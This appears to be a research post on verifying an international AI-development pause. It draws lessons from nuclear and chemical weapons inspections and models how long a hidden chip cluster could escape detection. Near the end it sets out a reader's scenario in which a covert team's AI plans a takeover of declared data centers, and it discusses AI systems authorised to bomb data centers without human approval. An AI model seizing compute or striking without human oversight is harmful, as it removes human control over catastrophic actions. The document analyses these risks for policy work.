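Shipping documents provided further evidence. Syria said it had bought a large quantity of barite, a heavy mineral, for radiation shielding in hospitals. Baker recounts that the documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and that Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

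Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. Intelligence tips were the main or only reason for the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq the agency had special postwar powers.

Routine inspections still had some value. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the standard NPT inspection agreement. States may have built secret plants because inspectors were watching the known ones. Early inspections also revealed that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

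### Soviet germs and Syrian gas

The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes founded around 1973. The treaty had no inspectors. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

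Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Russia agreed to visits by American and British experts, but these ended after disputes over access to military sites.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, put its staff at more than 30,000. One defector in about 15 years from a staff of that size is roughly 0.0002% per person per year, half the lowest rate Grimes estimated from American scandals. As with PRISM, the rate must have been higher among people who really understood the program. Even so, a very large project stayed mostly secret for far longer than an AI training run would take.

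Syria gave inspectors an incomplete declaration of its chemical weapons. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and threats of Western military strikes. A joint mission of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) eliminated the declared stockpile in about a year, according to Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. By 2014, doubts were growing about what Syria had left out. The OPCW set up a team to investigate, but the team's work depended on what the Syrian government would accept.

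Those doubts lasted until after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that OPCW inspectors found undeclared munitions in May 2026, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) credits both the inspectors and Syria's interim authorities with the find.

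Syrian authorities have since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In October they gave the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old chemical weapons program, according to Jeles's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (2026).

Inspectors suspected for 12 years that something was missing, but found it only when a new government helped them. An AI inspectorate could easily get stuck in the same way after finding a shortfall in its accounts.

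### The Additional Protocol

Before 1991, IAEA agreements concentrated on declared sites. Baker reports two explanations from experts: negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, and they thought most states could not build a complete nuclear supply chain of their own. Iraq proved both assumptions wrong. Most published AI verification designs depend on similar assumptions, that satellites and spies will find hidden data centers and that nobody could build a secret plant for frontier chips.

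In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the standard agreement. An IAEA booklet gives its main aim as assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities". It made three large changes:

- **Wider declarations.** States also report uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site.
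- **Access to undeclared places.** The IAEA can ask to visit any location with 24 hours' notice. For certain inspections at declared facilities, two hours is enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.
- **Environmental sampling.** Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories look for particles of nuclear material.

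Inspectors' right of access has limits. At an undeclared site, they begin by taking samples and may use other methods only if the results do not resolve the question. A state that says it cannot provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency in another way, for example at a neighboring site.

As of March 2023, 141 states had an Additional Protocol in force, according to an IAEA leaflet. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021. Before then, inspectors had used it to take samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found uranium particles at all three. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret enrichment plant while under the protocol. This may be because the protocol deters cheating, but it also means the protocol's ability to find such a plant is nearly untested.

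For states under the protocol, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all their nuclear material has remained in peaceful activities. It does so when it finds no indication of diversion, misuse of declared facilities, or undeclared material or activities, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

The IAEA bases its broader conclusion on the evidence it has, without first searching the whole country or estimating the chance that a secret site exists. It is also slow to reach this conclusion. For 2021, its evaluations were still open for 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force. The agency draws no conclusion about undeclared facilities in states without a protocol. An AI inspectorate could publish a similar finding about a country's chips, but other governments should not treat it as proof that the country has no hidden cluster.

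### A right that no state has used

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, solely to establish facts about a possible violation. The inspected state must give access but may protect sensitive information. Trapp notes that blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council. That is 31 of its 41 members, so a suspected state and a few allies cannot stop one.

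No state has ever requested such an inspection. Trapp attributes this to governments' fear of the political risks and to the possibility that a badly run inspection would damage the procedure itself. In 2013, the council gave the OPCW a stronger power in Syria, to inspect any site that a member identified, with no vote to stop it, but nobody used that either. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that after a chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection instead of launching air strikes.

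A government that requests an inspection has to reveal which site it suspects, which may endanger its source. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence and demand an inspection in return. An AI treaty could reduce these risks by giving each side a yearly quota of visits that everyone expects it to use, so a visit would not amount to an accusation. American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors had quotas of 10 to 28 visits a year under their missile treaties, but only at declared sites.

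### Three inspections or seven

The size of an inspection quota is partly a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in *War on the Rocks*, describes the early 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required inspections of suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

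Daley argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, given that inspections also created opportunities for espionage, and that neither came from a technical calculation. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley expects the same problem in a US–China agreement to declare large training runs in advance. More access would give more assurance but expose more secrets. Limiting access to protect those secrets would leave more doubt, which domestic opponents could use to demand still more access.

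In a search for hidden chips, the quality of the leads would matter much more than whether inspectors were allowed three visits or seven. In the earlier example, satellite analysts flag about 250 innocent sites and one real cluster. If inspectors chose among these at random, they would have a 1.2% chance of finding the cluster in three visits and a 2.8% chance in seven. They would need 126 visits for an even chance. At the Iraqi average of about nine person-days per inspection, that is only about 1,100 person-days, but few governments would open 126 factories and bases. If an informant narrowed the list to seven sites, a quota of seven visits would be enough.

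### How far chips resemble nuclear material

Uranium and plutonium leave traces. At Al Kibar, inspectors found particles nine months after the bombing, although Syria had cleared the site. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Once idle chips have been removed from a data center, they leave no residue to sample, so inspectors who arrive late may find no evidence that the chips were there.

Chips are easier to control at the factory. Baker notes that the supply chain for high-end chips is highly concentrated, while uranium and the equipment to process it come from many places. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that enrichment produces detectable emissions or needs large sites, whereas a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. Nuclear monitoring has therefore focused on the production of nuclear material. Chip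 plants are worth watching for the same reason, because a state can use the finished chips in an ordinary building.

Chips also lose value with age, while an old stockpile of plutonium-239 stays dangerous because its half-life is about 24,000 years. Chips that stayed hidden for 12 years, as Syria's munitions did, would be of little use unless the treaty had also stopped the development of better ones.

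But nuclear inspectors had years to find a secret program. Baker finds that the programs early safeguards missed all ended or came to light before they produced a weapon. Even learning about Natanz 17 years after Iran began its enrichment work was soon enough to matter. A state that already had a hidden cluster could finish a forbidden training run in 100 days, so discovery after two years, though quick compared with these nuclear cases, would come too late. Inspectors would have to find the cluster while the state was still building it or collecting the chips.

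### Searching a suspected site

Under Baker's plan, inspectors at known data centers would count the chips and read the identifiers of selected ones in the server rooms. An identifier that is not on the register would reveal an undeclared chip. If 1,000 of the 20,000 chips in a building were undeclared and the operator had mixed them with the others, reading the identifiers of 45 randomly chosen chips would give a 90% chance of finding at least one undeclared chip.

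Chips in a concealed room would not be in that sample. To find the room, inspectors would check the building against its declared design, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. The IAEA takes simple length measurements, examines satellite images and sometimes uses equipment that can detect nearby underground rooms or changes to a room.

At a factory or military base with no declared chips, the older cases suggest the following order:

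1. Inspectors watch every exit from the moment they arrive, because Iraq used the argument at the gate to move its equipment.
2. They compare the electricity supply and cooling with the building's stated purpose. The mismatch at Tarmiya was visible even after the Iraqis had removed the machines.
3. They look for server racks and fast network cables, and check the serial number of any AI chip against the register.
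4. They ask for purchase and delivery records and compare them with the suppliers' copies, as the IAEA did with Syria's barite.

Speed would matter more in inspections for hidden AI chips than it does for most weapons plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least 12 hours' notice and lets a state delay entry for up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country, five days in all. Servers for 5,000 H100s weigh about 80 tonnes, so they are much easier to move than the magnets that filled nearly a hundred Iraqi vehicles. Transformers and cooling pipes would take longer to remove, but on their own they would prove only that the building could have held a cluster.

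### The programs nobody found

The record includes only programs that became known, and South Africa's might have stayed secret. According to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, South Africa built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and announced this in 1993. It built them before it joined the NPT, so inspectors had not failed at their job, but the details are known largely because the government decided to reveal them.

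Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs remain unknown. States that want weapons for deterrence or prestige have to reveal them, and new leaders sometimes disclose their predecessors' secrets. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a state could use a forbidden model for research or cyber operations without telling anyone. Training also produces no signal comparable to the shock wave of a nuclear test, which sensors can detect from thousands of kilometers away.

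The six programs in the table could be nearly all the large ones that states have tried to hide since 1970, or only a third of them, so we cannot estimate a detection rate for hidden clusters from this record.

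## Models of a secret AI project and its chance of being found

Secret weapons programs have often lasted ten years or more before anyone exposed them. Whether that would be too late for AI depends on how fast a hidden project could advance. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, includes the most detailed public attempt to work this out. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040.

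The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict it. Plan A's authors see a 5 to 20% chance that something like it will happen, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarize an interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo.

Under the plan, the two governments take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that each side can audit. AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s, then pauses at a level above the best human experts, called top-expert-dominating AI. A state that had hidden some chips could secretly try to develop AI beyond that level.

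### How much China could hold back

The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the deal begins. This is an 80% interval, so the authors see a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The estimate rests on four main assumptions:

- China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently.
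- The United States carries out its side of the plan competently too, which includes tracing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.
- Joint control of chip factories keeps new chips from reaching the hidden project.
- Only "unambiguous evidence of violation" counts as detection. A project within the range might still have aroused suspicion.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, ten times the stock at the end of 2025. The interval then equals 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, or about a seventh to almost twice the size of Colossus 2. If the deal began after another year of growth, the same percentages would mean more chips.

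The authors and their readers have used several other figures for the hidden stock:

| Figure | Share of 200 million H100e | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 0.25% | The scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project |
| 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% | The model's median in July 2026, before allowing for detection |
| 3 million H100e | 1.5% | Scott Alexander's summary of the plan |

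The first two figures are both inside the interval but measure different things. The median of 1.5 million is what a diversion could collect if nobody discovered any of it, while the scenario follows one project that has a third as much. Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5%, just above the top of the interval.

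These estimates assume a much better count of chips than anyone has today. At the end of 2025, 1.4% of the world's stock was about 280,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China was 660,000. The interval is therefore plausible only if private owners declare most smuggled chips or inspectors find them. Outside estimates of China's stock could not confirm that this had happened, because their margin of error is also several hundred thousand H100e.

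The interval covers only Chinese cheating, but China would worry about American cheating too. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, the scenario gives the United States about 80% of the world's computing power before the deal and China 8%. China would therefore be hiding between 1.25% and 17.5% of its chips. If the United States hid the same share, it would have 2 to 28 million hidden H100e. Hiding chips would probably be harder for the United States, since public companies own most American chips and journalists follow those companies closely, but a Chinese negotiator would want a separate estimate of American cheating.

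### Why a hidden project would be slow

In the scenario's covert branch, China's project reaches top-expert-dominating AI in about 2043. Without a deal, the authors expect superintelligence by about 2030. One reader of the launch post asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years to do one year of work. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends mainly on computing power. The hidden project has 500,000 H100e, while the rest of the world has 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research.

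A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Davidson cites an estimate that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about five times faster once AI systems do most of the research. If the same rule works in reverse, a project with 1/r as much computing power takes about r^0.7 times as long.

| Comparison | Computing power | Time to do one year's work |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden project against one leading developer before the deal | 30 times less | 11 years |
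| 1.5 million H100e against all AI research before the deal | 67 times less | 19 years |
| 500,000 H100e against all AI research before the deal | 200 times less | 41 years |

The team gave the factor of 30 in a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. This factor is probably the fairest comparison, because one leading developer could have reached superintelligence without the others' chips. The resulting 11 years is close to Alexander's "somewhere north of a decade". But the rule is a simplification, and nobody has tested it on a project this much smaller than its rivals.

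Monitoring of legal AI systems would also slow the project down. By the mid-2030s, anyone could legally use AI systems as good as top human experts, but monitors would watch how people used them. The team thinks a secret project would find it very hard to get research help from these systems unnoticed.

The hidden chips would also wear out. A stock of 500,000 would shrink in ten years to about 174,000 if 10% failed each year, or about 54,000 if 20% did. A reader who thought most GPUs break after about five years of use raised this as a reason to worry less about covert projects.

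### Algorithms that reach the hidden project

Plan A requires AI developers to publish their research, so a hidden project could read nearly all of it. Plan A accepts this, but favors progress from more chips over progress from better algorithms, partly because a hidden project can copy an algorithm from a paper but can't copy a chip.

How long a chip shortage protects the deal depends on how fast published algorithms improve. If they cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of k each year, then after ln(30) / ln(k) years a hidden project with a thirtieth of a leading developer's chips could do what that developer could have done when the deal began. This takes about three years with the usual estimate of k = 3, ten years with k = 1.4, and almost 19 with k = 1.2.

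The hidden project would therefore need a decade only if the plan held algorithmic progress to less than half its usual rate. The authors expect publication to help slow progress, because a company has less reason to pay for research that its rivals can copy at once. One reader objected that companies would still benefit from being first. Another reported that a member of the team had accepted in a podcast interview that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

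This calculation is pessimistic in one respect. Many algorithmic improvements only work on very large clusters, so a project with few chips would gain little from them. One reader estimated that these improvements account for about 90% of algorithmic progress, but gave no source.

A sudden breakthrough could disrupt the plan even if average progress were slow. Some readers fear that researchers will discover a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The team replied that such leaps have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. The record partly supports this. By the estimate cited earlier, the transformer cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, so a hidden project with one-thirtieth as many chips would need almost two inventions of that size to catch up.

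Keeping algorithms secret would not necessarily help. One reader proposed limiting new research to people with security clearances, with the United States and China each stationing officials in the other's laboratories. Another reader pointed out that the two governments best able to run a covert project would then know about any breakthrough.

### Staying hidden until 2040

The team estimates a roughly 10% chance that a covert project reaches top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040. It is more worried that the deal itself will collapse or become much weaker by then, which it considers 50% likely.

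The 10% figure implies a high rate of detection. If every undetected project succeeded by 2040, monitors would need about a 21% chance of finding a project each year for ten years (0.79^10 ≈ 10%). If only half succeeded by then, 15% a year would be enough. At 21% a year, a project would stay hidden for about five years on average. The six weapons programs in the previous section lasted roughly ten years, and that sample excludes any programs that were never discovered.

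Results may be better for AI, because detection gets more likely as people leave the project, new leaders take over and intelligence agencies spend more time looking. One reader added that hiding chips might become more shameful under a long-lasting deal, and that officials might be tempted to sell the hidden chips to a buy-back program. A slow project leaves more time for all of these to happen.

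The scenario also depends on technology that does not exist yet. In it, governments are very confident by 2040 that nobody has a covert project, because they have reliable lie detectors and AI systems that can check private records without revealing them. The team puts the chance of reliable lie detectors at about two-thirds if AI pauses at the level of top experts, and at about 95% with superintelligence.

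A two-thirds chance that lie detectors will be invented is not much to rely on. Even if they exposed 90% of covert projects wherever governments used them, they would add only a 60% chance of detection, because they may never be invented. The officials who knew about the project would also have to agree to a test. The team has said that the case for Plan A does not depend on lie detectors, and that a project with 500,000 H100e would very likely be found without them, though it is less sure of this.

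The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and that it still has "substantial uncertainty". It thinks more research could improve the analysis a lot. The 10% is best read as a summary of the team's judgment, since no direct evidence from AI supports the detection rates behind it.

### A small lead in a world full of chips

Plan A lets declared computing power keep growing during the pause. Davidson calls this build-up "dry tinder" because it would allow a much faster race if the deal broke down. Total computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Under the rule used to convert computing power into research speed, AI research would then go 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. Progress that once took a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

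Those speeds are probably too high. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* replied that some steps take a fixed time. Extra chips would not speed up an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. But even if a year's progress took two months, governments would have little time to respond.

The build-up also makes a hidden project more dangerous. One reader worried that a covert team with the world's smartest AI could use it to plan a takeover of a few percent of the declared clusters, then run the AI on them. If the world had 20 billion H100e by 2033, 1% would be 200 million, or 400 times the hidden project's own stock. A robot industry would also already exist for the AI to use.

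That reader would prefer to destroy many of the existing chips, along with the chip factories and the most advanced lithography machines. A covert team would then have nothing large to take over, and any attempt to build new factories would be easy to notice. The reader thought espionage was more than 70% likely to uncover a covert project in that world.

The AI Futures Project replied that destroying the supply chain might make a small hidden stock more valuable. A project with 100,000 GPUs has little advantage while everyone else has powerful AI. If no one else had AI chips, it could spend ten years improving its algorithms and end up far ahead. The team did not think it was obvious which plan was safer, and that seems right, because Plan A makes a hidden lead harder to get but easier to exploit.

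The proposal relies on the threat of destroying data centers to protect against a race. The United States would put nearly all of its new data centers in Mongolia, where China could bomb them, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working without regular messages from the other side. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Kokotajlo said that if the deal fails, the aim is to return to roughly the situation before it.

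Davidson doubts that this would work. A government would have to detect the violation within days, destroy the data centers before anyone could defend them, and be willing to do it. Davidson worries most about the last condition, because both countries would lose most of their computing power, and perhaps their robot factories too. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Davidson's criticism constructive.

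The threat also doesn't affect the hidden chips, because nobody can bomb a cluster without knowing where it is. It would at most keep a covert team from using the declared chips.

Davidson tentatively prefers the opposite plan, which would stop the growth in chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Forethought's main argument for it is that governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips that had become valuable. The plan would also leave less hardware available for a sudden burst of AI progress. However, it helps covert projects, because software leaks more easily than hardware. To counter this, Davidson suggests tighter security, algorithms that work only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on any hardware except the declared clusters.

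### What silence from three sources is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden cluster. It searches using satellite images, informants and chip records, and finds nothing with any of them. If the cluster exists, satellite images miss it 50% of the time, informants 40% and chip records 30%. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes for now that none of the sources raises false alarms.

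If the sources fail independently, the calculation is:

1. The chance that all three miss a real cluster is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%.
2. The chance that a cluster exists and all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.06, or 1.2%.
3. The chance that there is no cluster, and so nothing to find, is 80%.
4. The chance that a cluster exists, given the silence, is 1.2 / (1.2 + 80), or about 1.5%.

If the failures overlap completely, whatever hides a cluster from the chip records also hides it from the satellites and informants, so all three miss a real cluster 30% of the time. If none of them detects a cluster, the chance that one exists falls only to 6 / (6 + 80), or about 7%, which is no lower than if the government had used the best source alone.

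The truth is probably in between. All three sources could miss chips that a state bought before the deal, never declared, and installed at an existing military base with carefully chosen staff. Smuggled chips in a new building are more likely to show up in at least one of them.

The same problem arises when the government finds no evidence for several years. If it treated the second year as a new test, the 1.5% estimate would fall to about 0.1%. But if the satellites missed the cluster because it is underground, they will miss it again the next year.

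The starting estimate also matters, so two governments could see the same lack of evidence and reach very different conclusions. A more suspicious government that began at 50% would end at about 6% if the sources were independent and 23% if they overlapped completely. Readers of *AI 2040* disagreed about how likely a covert project would be. One expected neither country to attempt one, since both would have signed the deal out of fear of AI. Another replied that in simple models of two rivals, each gains power from an AI slightly stronger than the deal allows, however low the limit is.

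### False alarms and ambiguous findings

Real sources also give false alarms. Suppose each of the three does so 10% of the time. The table shows the probability of a hidden cluster after each combination of results, again assuming a 20% starting probability and independent sources.

| Result | Chance of a hidden cluster |
|---|---|
| No alarms | 2% |
| Alarm from satellites only | 16% |
| Alarm from chip records only | 30% |
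| Alarms from informants and chip records | 85% |
| Alarms from all three | 98% |

A single alarm doesn't settle whether there is a secret project, even when it comes from the best source. A satellite alarm alone slightly lowers the government's suspicion, from 20% to 16%, because the lack of alarms from the other two sources outweighs it.

Two alarms are strong evidence only if they have separate causes. An informant might have heard a rumor that started with a mistake in the chip records. The two alarms would then count as one, and the chance of a cluster would be about 49% instead of 85%. This double counting is hard to spot when intelligence agencies do not reveal their sources.

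Honest states would regularly face false accusations. With these numbers, there is a 27% chance of at least one false alarm each time the government checks all three sources, and a 96% chance over ten yearly checks. A deal that would collapse after a false alarm would be unlikely to last until 2040.

How sure a government should be before it acts depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If F is the harm from acting against an innocent state and M is the harm from ignoring a real project, the government should act when the chance of a violation is above F / (F + M). Questioning the other government does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a small suspicion justifies it. If wrongly suspending the deal would be four times as bad as missing a real project, the threshold for suspending it is 80%.

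This supports the gradual escalation that Baker and colleagues recommend. Suppose chip records alone raise an alarm that puts the chance of a cluster at 30%. If inspectors then visit the suspected site and find nothing, the chance falls to about 4%, assuming they would find a real cluster 90% of the time.

A refusal to admit inspectors is harder to interpret. Suppose a state with a secret project would refuse 80% of the time, and a state without one would refuse 30% of the time to protect other secrets. A refusal then raises the probability of a secret project only from 30% to about 54%. The rival could remain under suspicion for months without giving anyone proof.

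The AI Futures Project's interval of 0.1% to 1.4% depends on how the United States would respond to ambiguous evidence, because the estimate treats a secret project as undetected until the evidence is unambiguous. If a government acted on a 54% chance that a secret project existed, its rival could hide fewer chips, but almost half of the government's accusations would be wrong.

If a hidden project needs more than ten years, governments can spend several months investigating. They would not have that time in the race that Davidson fears, where a delay of even a few days might be fatal. Davidson suggests that AI systems could be programmed to bomb data centers as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. Such a system would have to be extremely reliable. With a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, it would have a 97% chance of bombing someone by mistake within ten years. To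 keep that chance below 1%, it could average no more than about one false alarm in 360,000 days.
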